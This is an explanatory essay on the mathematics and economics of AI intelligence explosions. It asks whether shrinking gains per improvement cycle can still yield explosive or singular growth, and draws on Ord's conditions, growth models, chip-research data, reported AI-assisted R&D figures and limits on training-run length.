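# Can AI Capability Growth Become Explosive When Each Improvement Cycle Gains Less Than the Last?

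## What does it mean for an improvement cycle to bring diminishing gains?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI, each better system speeds up the making of the next, and advances that would have taken years take months or less. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design still better ones and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit a step that Good left implicit, that the process can repeat. One system builds a second that is better at AI research, the second builds a third, and so on.

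The obvious objection to Good's argument is that the improvements may get smaller. He argued that each machine can build a better one, but not how much better. Suppose a system that scores 100 on some scale of capability builds a successor that scores 120, which builds one that scores 130, which builds one that scores 135. The gains are 20, 10 and 5 points, and if they keep halving, no system in the line will ever reach 140.

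The assumption is plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts diminishing returns first among the frictions that could hold back AI progress. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. Yet Chan, Winter and their colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think the evidence so far favours the possibility of an explosion. For that to happen despite diminishing returns, something has to make up for the shrinking gains. The halving example, for instance, doesn't specify how long each step took or how many researchers worked on it.

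### Cycles, gains and the shape of growth

In an improvement cycle, an AI system helps to produce a better system, which then takes over the work. The generation time is the calendar time one cycle takes, a term Ord borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The gain per cycle is the capability added.

A gain can be measured as an amount or a percentage, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a system's capability rises from 100 to 150, 210, 280 and then 360 over four cycles. The amount gained grows from 50 to 60 to 70 to 80, while the percentage gained shrinks from 50% to 40% to 33% to 29%. This system "gains less each round" only if gains are measured as percentages.

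The choice of scale causes similar trouble. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so equal steps in Elo multiply a player's odds of winning by equal factors. Ord points out that the same progress is therefore exponential when measured in odds. For AI in general, people seldom agree on which scale is the natural one, and Ord is not sure that the question always has an answer.

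Four patterns of growth matter for the question of explosion. They describe capability against calendar time, not against the number of cycles.

| Pattern | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | the same amount each year |
| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | the same percentage each year |
| Super-exponential | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | a rising percentage: 10, 20, 30, 40 |
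| Singular | 100 | 133 | 200 | 400 | no finite value | passes every finite level before year 4 |

The singular row follows a toy model that Ord credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers run on computers, and their work doubles the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit inside four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity like this. People who use such models mean that the curve may fit well for a while, until a limit the model omits takes over.

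Growth can be super-exponential without being singular. If the percentages in the third row keep rising by ten points a year, capability soon becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. Super-exponential growth counts as explosive whether or not it is singular. Steady growth at a high percentage is fast but not explosive, though it isn't necessarily safe. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

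Smaller gains per cycle do not determine which of these rows applies. A system that gains 10% in a twelve-month cycle and then 8% in a six-month cycle has sped up from 10% a year to nearly 17%, even though it gained less in the second cycle. Whether the speedup can continue depends on how quickly the cycles shorten compared with how quickly the gains shrink.

### Three meanings of diminishing returns

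"Diminishing returns" also has more than one meaning. Sometimes it means that each improvement cycle adds less than the one before, say 10%, then 8%, then 6%.

Diminishing gains can also mean that each equal improvement takes more work than the last. For example, the first 10% improvement might take a hundred researchers one year, and the next 10% might take a hundred and fifty researchers the same time. Economists call this "fishing out" because people tend to find the easiest improvements first.

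Diminishing gains can also mean that extra researchers working at the same time add less than the earlier ones did, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Economists call this stepping on toes. Growth models represent it with a duplication parameter (lambda) and represent fishing out with a difficulty parameter (beta). The ratio of lambda to beta gives the returns to research effort, r.

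Any of the three can occur alone. Suppose a company's hundred researchers raise capability by 10% every six months, and the company switches from releasing a model every six months to every three. Each release now improves on the last by about 5%. The gain per cycle has halved, although the research has not become harder, the researchers are not hindering each other, and progress per year is unchanged.

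Suppose a lone researcher works through a list of ideas, best first. No colleagues duplicate the work, but each further 10% rise in capability takes longer than the last. If the researcher releases a new system after every 10% rise, the gain per cycle never shrinks, and the growing difficulty only lengthens the generation time, the time between releases.

Duplication can reduce the gain from adding researchers even when good ideas are plentiful. Two teams that cannot see each other's notebooks will test some of the same ideas, so together they might make one and a half times the progress of a single team. The second team adds less than the first, but if good ideas are plentiful, the field does not get harder and the two teams will make just as much progress again next year.

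Hiring can make up for harder problems, though it helps less where the new people duplicate work. No remedy is needed where each cycle gains less because releases come more quickly.

### What happened with computer chips

Computer chips are the standard example of research that gets harder while progress keeps its pace. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity that engineers call Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research that took. Their accounting fits on one line:

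growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" bases its growth rate on the steady doubling of transistors per chip every two years, which is about 35% a year with continuous compounding. To estimate the number of researchers, the 2017 working-paper version adds up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divides it by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher's contribution to it must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

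If each two-year doubling counts as one cycle, the gain per cycle stayed at 100% and the generation time at two years, while the effort per cycle rose by a factor of 18. By these figures, a workforce kept at its 1971 size would have needed about 36 years to achieve the doubling that the industry was completing in two.

The factor of 18 depends on whose spending counts as chip research, and Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole industry range from 8 to 26. It also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If doubling the researchers raised their joint output by only about 40%, an 18-fold workforce would do a little over four times the work, and much of the fall in output per head would come from researchers duplicating each other's work (stepping on toes) rather than from ideas getting harder to find (fishing out). Bloom and colleagues regard an adjustment of that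 size as extreme, and even with it they find that research is getting harder.

A more basic complaint concerns the baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary, points out that after some 25 doublings chips were about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling was a vastly larger step than the first and it is no surprise that it took more people. Measured by density added, each researcher's productivity has risen more than a millionfold. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording. They define an idea as a percentage improvement, call this a convenient definition, and say that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The percentage is the right measure for the question of explosive growth, because an explosion means a rising percentage rate, and in chips even a constant rate took 18 times as many people.

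Adding researchers does not always offset falling research productivity. Bloom and colleagues find that in the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s while research productivity fell 41-fold, so growth slowed by a factor of nearly two.

In all these cases the extra researchers were people, whom somebody had to train and pay. Better chips helped chip designers by making better design software possible, but they could not replace the designers. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ from earlier technologies in this respect. As AI systems take over more of the tasks of AI research, each improvement in the systems speeds up a larger share of the work. At full automation, a better system amounts to a larger research workforce.

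### How much AI research AI systems already do

AI already does some of the work of developing AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Code is probably the easier part to hand over to AI. A broader measure is the share of research and development work that AI systems complete on their own, with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, citing a second company report, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September.

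Neither number should be read as a speed. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the company polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

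The newest outside figure is lower again. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A large caveat is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

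These figures have different baselines, so eight, four and two do not form a series. But if some steps remain slow, the pace of development should rise by less than the output of code. Anthropic identifies code review as one slow step, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. As of June, people still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust, and Claude was markedly worse than they were at setting goals. Anthropic did not claim that its systems could design their own successors.

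If the gains from each cycle shrink as this automation proceeds, four things might compensate. Cycles might get shorter, so more fit into a year. More AI researchers might work in parallel, since a company can run as many copies of a system as its chips allow. Computing power might grow, which would help both to run those researchers and to test their ideas. And better systems might bring in more revenue to reinvest. These four overlap, because revenue buys chips and chips run the researchers, so a forecast that adds them up as if they were independent will count some of their effect twice.

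## When do shrinking gains add up to unlimited growth?

Shorter cycles, more researchers, more chips and more revenue can make up for shrinking gains only if the gains add up without limit, which depends on how quickly they shrink. Gains that keep halving, such as 20, 10, 5 and so on, form a convergent series, so their sum stays below a finite limit, in this case 40. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but they form a divergent series, so their sum eventually passes any finite number.

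MathWorld, an online reference work, attributes the proof to Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar. Oresme left the first two terms alone and grouped the rest into blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 terms and so on. The first block, 1/3 + 1/4, is greater than 1/4 + 1/4, which is 1/2. The next block, the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, is greater than four eighths, which is also 1/2. Every later block exceeds 1/2 in the same way, and there are infinitely many blocks, so the sum grows without limit.

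### A series for gains and a series for time

An improvement process involves two series, one of gains and one of generation times. Many growth models merge them into a single rate of progress. Ord keeps them apart in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where the gain and the generation time can each change from one cycle to the next. He proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

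- the gains, as amounts, sum to infinity (Ord's "boundlessness condition");
- the generation times sum to a finite total (his "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes turn on fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time).

Growth is singular, meaning that capability passes every finite level before a fixed date, exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. If the generation times sum to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never exceeds its starting level plus that sum, even if infinitely many cycles finish. If both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish before a fixed date, and their gains add up without limit.

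Even enormous gains per cycle do not make growth singular if the cycle durations sum to infinity. Ord illustrates this with a process whose nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. Capability starts at 1, rises to 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first three cycles, and reaches a number with 620 digits in the fourth. These four cycles take just over two units of time, but the growth is not singular because the sum of 1/n is infinite. A process that adds only 1/n to capability in its nth cycle is singular if that cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, because its gains sum to infinity and its durations sum to a finite total.

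The theorem concerns how long each cycle takes, not how long capability takes to double. Suppose every cycle takes a year and squares the system's capability, from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. The average doubling time falls from 110 days in the first year to 55 in the second and 27 in the third, and continues towards zero. But only one cycle finishes each year, so capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. The same holds whenever cycles have a minimum length, however short.

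In real research, improvements arrive at irregular times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each improvement arrives after a random wait. When all improvements are the same percentage size, luck affects only the date of any singularity. Growth is certain to be singular if the expected waits sum to a finite total, and certain not to be otherwise.

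Li and colleagues apply this to a series from Chan and colleagues, in which software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the last. The infinite series sums to 19 months. If the waits are random and each improvement doubles quality, the singular date falls between 9.7 and 31.9 months in 90% of cases. Li and colleagues offer these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts. That caution is sensible, because the first nine doublings take 17.3 of the 19 months and infinitely many more have to fit into the remaining time, with the twentieth taking less than a day.

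### Why speed cannot lift a ceiling

Faster cycles can't make capability grow without limit if the gains shrink too quickly. Suppose successive systems improve on their predecessors by 50%, 25%, 12.5%, and so on. Capability is then the starting level multiplied by 1.5, then by 1.25, then by 1.125. OEIS's *A079555*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the value of this infinite product as 2.384, so no system in the series will ever be 2.4 times as capable as the original.

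After five cycles, the system is at 2.31 times its starting level and has little left to gain, whether each cycle takes a year or a week. Faster cycles bring the system close to its ceiling sooner, but they don't raise the ceiling.

Percentage gains, like amounts, can show whether capability has a ceiling. Written as fractions, the percentage gains here are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which sum to 1. Multiplying together one plus each fraction gives the final capability as a multiple of its starting level. This multiple is at least one plus the sum of the fractions and at most e (about 2.72) raised to the power of that sum, so the ceiling here is between 2 and 2.72 times the starting level. More generally, capability grows without limit exactly when the fractions sum to infinity. The choice between amounts and percentages therefore doesn't affect whether there is a ceiling, even though it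 can affect whether the gains count as shrinking.

Ord points out that if a measure of capability grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and by the same date. Choosing between the raw measure and its logarithm can therefore affect whether growth counts as super-exponential, but not whether it is singular. The exception is a scale with a built-in maximum, such as a success rate. If a system makes half as many errors after each cycle, the average time between its errors keeps doubling without limit, but its success rate only rises towards 100%.

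A ceiling on capability can be high. If the percentage gain starts at 100 and falls by a tenth each cycle, to 90, 81, 73 and so on, the series also converges, but capability can approach about 3,500 times its starting level. Showing that the series converges therefore rules out singular growth but not an enormous rise in capability, which could be super-exponential for much of the way if cycles shorten fast enough.

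### One sequence of gains at three speeds

Suppose instead that the gains shrink more slowly, with capability rising by one unit per cycle, from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and so on. The percentage gains still shrink each cycle, from 100 to 50, 33, 25 and so on, but capability has no ceiling. The shape of its growth over time depends entirely on how long each cycle takes. The table shows the time elapsed under three assumptions about the length of the nth cycle.

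| Cycles completed | Capability | Latest gain | Time, if each cycle takes 1 | Time, if cycle n takes 1/n | Time, if cycle n takes 1/n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 4 | 33% | 3 | 1.83 | 1.361 |
| 10 | 11 | 10% | 10 | 2.93 | 1.550 |
| 100 | 101 | 1% | 100 | 5.19 | 1.635 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.644 |

If every cycle takes the same time, capability grows linearly. If the nth cycle takes 1/n as long as the first, capability grows exponentially. The tenth cycle, for example, brings a tenth of the first cycle's percentage gain but takes a tenth of the time, so the percentage gained per unit of time stays the same. Each tenfold rise in capability then takes about 2.3 times as long as the first cycle.

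With durations of 1/n², the tenth cycle brings a tenth of the first cycle's percentage gain but takes only a hundredth of the time. The growth rate per unit of time is therefore ten times as high as in the first cycle, and it keeps rising. All the cycles together take about 1.645 units of time, and capability passes every finite level before then. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same divide when he modelled computers that design faster computers. According to Ord, Moravec noticed that a speed-up proportional to the square of the number of generations is enough for a singularity, while one proportional to the number itself is not.

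So gains of 100%, 50%, 33% and so on are compatible with linear, exponential and singular growth. We also can't tell much about the ceiling from the first few cycles. A system whose gains start at 100% and halve each cycle can never exceed 4.8 times its starting level, yet after two cycles it is at the same level as the system in the table.

### How much shorter must the cycles get?

The three cases belong to a more general rule. Suppose that the amount gained in a cycle scales as A^a, where A is capability at the start of the cycle, and that the cycle's duration scales as A^(−b). The exponent a describes how gains respond to capability. If it is below one, percentage gains shrink as capability rises, and if it is below zero, the amounts shrink as well. The exponent b describes how strongly better systems shorten the cycle. Then, for any a below one:

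growth is singular exactly when a + b is greater than 1

If each cycle adds A^a to capability A, then after many cycles capability is roughly proportional to n^(1/(1−a)), where n is the number of cycles. That is n when a is 0, n² when a is 1/2, and the square root of n when a is −1. All of these grow without limit, so the boundlessness condition holds. Substituting this capability into the formula for duration shows that the nth cycle takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n^(b/(1−a)). The sum of these times is finite exactly when the exponent b/(1−a) exceeds 1, so b must be greater than 1 − a. Growth is exponential when a + b = 1 and slower when a + b is less than 1.

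When a = 1/2, each quadrupling of capability doubles the amount gained per cycle, so the percentage gain per cycle halves. If cycle length also halves with each quadrupling, percentage growth per year stays the same. If cycle length instead falls to 40% of its previous value, the yearly growth rate rises by a quarter with each quadrupling, and growth is singular. When a is lower, cycles have to shorten faster for growth to be singular. Cycle length must fall faster than 1/capability at a = 0, and faster than 1/capability² at a = −1.

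*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves a version of this for continuous growth, without separate cycles. If capability always grows at least as fast as some positive constant times A^p, with p above one, it passes every finite level by a date that the paper bounds. If capability never grows faster than some constant times A^p, with p at or below one, it stays finite at every date. The exponent p corresponds to a + b.

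The upper bound on the time until the singularity simplifies to one divided by the product of p − 1 and the current growth rate. For a system that grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, that is two years if p = 1.5 and ten years if p = 1.1. When p is near one, a small error in it therefore moves the bound by years or decades. The bound also holds only if the inequality remains true at every level of capability up to the singularity, which no measurement of today's systems could establish.

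The rule can fail when a is greater than one, which means that percentage gains grow from cycle to cycle. In that case, a + b can exceed one even if cycles don't get shorter. A smooth model would then predict singular growth, but a process with fixed-length cycles cannot produce it. This problem does not arise when a is below one, because a + b can then exceed one only if b is positive, which means that cycles get shorter.

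The other limit matters more for the objection from diminishing returns. A power of A never gives a ceiling, however negative the power, so the rule assumes the boundlessness condition. Ord notes that the standard models from growth economics do the same. In them, harder problems slow progress but cannot stop it, which he regards as a by-product of the simple power-law form. Someone who expects AI progress to level off is therefore arguing that no fixed value of a describes its whole course, rather than that a is lower.

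### When effort grows, the gains change

So far the gains have been given in advance. In practice the gain in a cycle depends on how much research effort goes into it:

gain per cycle = effort × gain per unit of effort

Suppose each unit of effort yields half as much as it did in the cycle before. Whether the gains add up to unlimited growth then depends on how effort changes from one cycle to the next.

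| Effort | Gains in successive cycles | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 ... | 2 |
| grows 1.5-fold per cycle | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 ... | 4 |
| doubles each cycle | 1, 1, 1, 1 ... | no limit |

Increasing research effort 1.5-fold each cycle doubles the total gain compared with constant effort, but the total stays finite. If effort doubles each cycle, the total grows without limit, even though research gets harder at the same rate in both cases. The chip industry kept its gains steady by adding researchers. The table assumes that twice the effort gives twice the gain. If researchers duplicate one another's work, effort has to grow faster to produce the same results.

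The economist Charles Jones built this dependence on growing effort into an influential growth model in 1995. In the model, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth in technology, but an exponentially growing number can. In Jones's account, technology itself had made that population growth possible. Models of an intelligence explosion replace the growing population with AI systems that do research, so research effort rises with capability.

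Feeding capability back into effort does not always remove the ceiling on capability. Suppose capability starts at 1, effort always equals capability, and each unit of effort adds 0.5 to capability in the first cycle, then half as much in each cycle as in the one before. Capability then grows by 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, approaching a ceiling of 2.38. With effort fixed at 1, the ceiling would be 2. The feedback raises it by only 0.38 because effort grows by the same shrinking percentages, when it would have to double every cycle to keep adding 0.5 to capability.

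The result changes if the yield falls as capability rises rather than as cycles accumulate. Suppose research becomes half as productive whenever capability doubles. At fixed effort, each cycle then adds 1/A, so a is −1. Capability still grows without limit, because a cycle that adds little capability also uses up few of the remaining ideas and makes the next cycle only slightly harder. If effort equals capability, the extra effort offsets the lower productivity, so each cycle adds 1 and a rises to 0, as in the earlier table, where capability went 1, 2, 3, 4. Singular growth then requires b to exceed 1, compared with 2 at fixed effort.

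The second assumption seems more natural for research that works through a stock of ideas, because finishing a cycle doesn't by itself make the next discovery harder. The first would suit a method that becomes less effective each time it is used, such as a system that keeps rewriting the same small piece of its own software. Forecasters need to state which assumption they are making. We can also learn little from a record of shrinking gains unless we know how much effort went into each one.

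### Explosive growth without a singularity

Many models of AI progress dispense with cycles and treat improvement as continuous. Capability then rises at some rate f(A) that depends only on its current level. A small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all those small times:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular exactly when this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay positive, because capability can't get past a level where the rate of improvement falls to zero. The integral serves the same purpose as the sum of generation times, but unlike the sum, it doesn't show whether a process speeds up because its gains are larger or because its cycles are shorter.

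For f(A) = A, the integral grows like the logarithm of capability, which has no limit, so growth is exponential and capability never reaches infinity. For f(A) = A², the integral is finite (1/A₀), so growth is singular. Among powers of A, only those above one give singular growth, and the same powers give super-exponential growth. A modeller who uses only powers could easily but wrongly conclude that the two always go together.

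Super-exponential growth does not always make capability infinite in finite time. In Ord's counterexample, capability A grows at the rate f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit as capability rises, so growth is super-exponential. But the time needed to reach capability A, which is the integral of 1/f(A), grows like log log A. This rises very slowly but has no limit, so capability is finite at every date. The logarithm of capability grows exponentially, so capability takes as long to go from 10 to 100 as it does to go from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million.

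Ord suggests that such a rate might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers learn a little from one another's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also preferred this form to a higher power of A, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

In a smooth model, explosive growth without a singularity occurs only in a narrow band of cases. Replacing log A with its square is enough to make growth singular, and Ord accepts that duplicated work or harder problems could easily slow growth enough to take it out of the band. The band is much wider when improvements come in separate cycles. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, every process whose percentage gain per cycle rises without limit is super-exponential, and none is singular. Ord therefore treats explosive growth without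 a singularity as the default. Li and colleagues reach a similar result for a smooth model with a fixed delay before each improvement helps with further research. The delay makes growth that would have been singular doubly exponential, like Ord's A log A.

### Singular on paper

The theorem classifies growth by what happens after infinitely many cycles, and some processes it classes as singular grow very slowly for as long as anyone could watch them. If the nth cycle adds 1/n, it takes 12,367 cycles to gain more than 10 units. Gaining more than 20 takes 272,400,600 cycles, according to Watkins in the online mathematics magazine *Plus*. For more than 100, the number of cycles has 44 digits, according to OEIS's *A082912*, which quotes the mathematics writer Julian Havil's estimate that a computer adding a billion terms a second would need more than 10^26 years to reach that total.

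Shorter cycles do not help much. Suppose that the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the previous one. Both conditions for a singularity hold, and capability in the model grows without limit as time approaches two years. But by the thirtieth cycle the system has gained a little less than 4 units, and that cycle must take only 0.06 seconds. If the process stalls there because nothing can design, train and test a new AI system so quickly, the total gain is still only about 4 units, despite the singularity in the model.

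Ord's example in which cycle n gains 1/n and takes 1/n^1.01 units of time is slower still. It becomes singular after about 100.6 units of time, but by time 100 it has gained only 516 units. A process that starts at 1 and grows at a steady 10% per unit of time would have reached nearly 14,000 by then. Ord's process overtakes it only in the last 10^-60 of a unit of time before the singularity.

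## How short can an improvement cycle become?

The oldest mathematical case for an explosion relies on speed. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses a smooth model in which money buys AI researchers, who make computing cheaper. Ord's simplified version is a toy model in which doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on.

In Solomonoff's model, c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machines, and A is a constant:

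dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The community therefore grows as fast as the money can buy machines, and the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the community's size. Solomonoff chose A so that the original community halves the cost of computing every four years, the pace he assumed in 1985. A community twice as large would halve it every two years.

If a year's spending at starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community, c becomes infinite after just over four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices soon offset the smaller budget. Solomonoff did not expect c to actually become infinite, but he thought hundredfold growth in 11 years very likely. He warned that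 the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because this had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Hans Moravec (1999) first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, and that computers add to W in proportion to their speed. These assumptions produce a singularity. He thought the first was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. He found that a singularity still occurs if computing power grows as the square of W, but not if it grows only in proportion to W. Computing power would grow as the square of W if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to W. *SIMPLER Equations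 for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that any power of W above one is enough.

Solomonoff's model assumes that each researcher always adds the same percentage, so it leaves out the growing difficulty of research. The effect of this omission is fairly small. The chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold over 21 or 22 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If researchers' speed doubled each time, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the toy series would end after four years and eight months instead of four years.

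More seriously, both Solomonoff and Moravec omit the time between thinking of an improvement and having it available. A new chip also needs a factory, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the time the factory's concrete takes to set.

### The parts of a present-day cycle

Software has shorter cycles than hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

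To make a better language model, a company comes up with ideas and runs experiments to find out which ones work. It then pretrains the model, usually on enormous amounts of text, which gives the model most of its general abilities. Post-training sharpens particular skills and shapes the model's behaviour. After testing, the company uses the new model for research, which completes the cycle. AI researchers that think faster can spend less time finding ideas and writing code, but they don't directly shorten a step in which chips have to work through a set amount of computation.

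Pretraining is the best-documented of these slow steps. In July 2025, Emberson and Edelman of the research group Epoch AI estimated that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. They expected this growth to stop, because a very long run would be outperformed by a shorter one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. They estimated that the longest sensible run is 8.6 months (90% range 6.1 to 14.2), which companies would reach around May 2027 if the trend continued.

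A simple calculation reproduces the 8.6 months. It assumes that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, and that a training run uses the best of both available when it starts. If the finishing date is fixed, a run of length L does an amount of effective computation proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch's inputs are a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar. These make g about 1.4 a year, so 1/g is 8.6 months.

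By the same rule, faster progress makes shorter runs worthwhile. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use, the longest sensible run is 5.6 months. If software progress became ten times as fast, that limit would fall to less than three weeks. The length of today's runs is therefore partly a commercial choice, and it is weak evidence of how short a run could be if a company had reason to hurry.

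Actual runs are shorter than the limit. In March 2025, the research organisation Forethought put them at about three months. Chan and colleagues said three months or more in 2026, but they relied on the same Epoch work as Forethought, so their figure is not a new measurement.

### Why release dates are a poor guide

New models now come out more often than every three months. Forethought estimated that the usual gap between frontier models in March 2025 was one to two years. According to company documents that Chan and colleagues cite, OpenAI was describing GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra in September. Some of this change comes from how the models are numbered. GPT-5 was already out in September 2025, so going from GPT-5 to GPT-6 still took about a year.

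When projects overlap, the generation time is longer than the time between releases. Suppose a company's projects each take six months from first design to finished system, and it starts one and finishes another every two months. A system finished in June can shape the whole design of a project only if that project starts in June or later, and the first such project finishes in December. The generation time is therefore six months, three times the gap between releases.

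Release dates can also mislead because companies use new systems internally first, so a system may be doing research well before the public sees it. Several releases may also share one pretrained model and differ only in post-training. To find the generation time, an outsider would need to know when each system began contributing to its successor and when that successor took over, but release announcements include neither date.

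### When one part cannot be shortened

A step with a fixed length limits how much the whole cycle can shrink:

cycle length = fixed part + (remaining part ÷ speed-up)

Suppose a cycle takes six months, three of which are a training run that nobody can shorten. If everything else becomes twice as fast, the cycle takes four and a half months. If everything else becomes ten times as fast, it takes 3.3 months. However fast the AI researchers become, the cycle can't take less than three months, so the company can complete at most twice as many cycles a year. If the fixed part were one month, the limit would be six times as many, and if it were one week, 26 times.

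After the tenfold speed-up, training takes up about 90% of the cycle, so speeding up the other work further hardly shortens the cycle. The company would then gain far more from cutting a month off training than from doubling its researchers' speed.

The fixed part limits the number of cycles but not the gain from each one. While one model trains, researchers can prepare improvements for the next, and faster researchers will prepare more of them. Their speed then increases the gain per cycle instead of shortening the cycle. This also has limits, because some ideas depend on seeing how the new model turns out. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence, and they know of no direct evidence on how far slow steps would hold back AI progress.

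### Ways round long training runs

One way around the problem is to use some of the gains in training efficiency to shorten training runs. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in efficiency. A company could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable system. Shortening the run would then use up about a third of the efficiency gain, measured in doublings.

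Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing acceleration driven by better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough note, starts with his central guess that software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. The number of doublings therefore rises from five to six, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

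On this argument, retraining can slow an acceleration but cannot stop it, because it adds only one to the finite number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress. The delay is proportionally larger in more extreme scenarios, where fewer doublings are needed. If one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two.

The note also includes a simulation in which the delay is much longer. In it, full automation of AI research arrives when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the simulated software then takes to reach infinity for different initial training run lengths.

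| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Runs start at 30 days | Runs start at 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation with 100-day runs, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long, compared with 20% longer in the earlier calculation. The results differ because of how suddenly automation arrives. In the calculation, companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time research is fully automated. In the simulation, research speeds up while runs are still as long as today's. Which result is the better guide depends on whether companies see full automation coming. The simulation also doesn't quite model retraining from scratch, because it keeps adding training to one system without discarding the earlier training.

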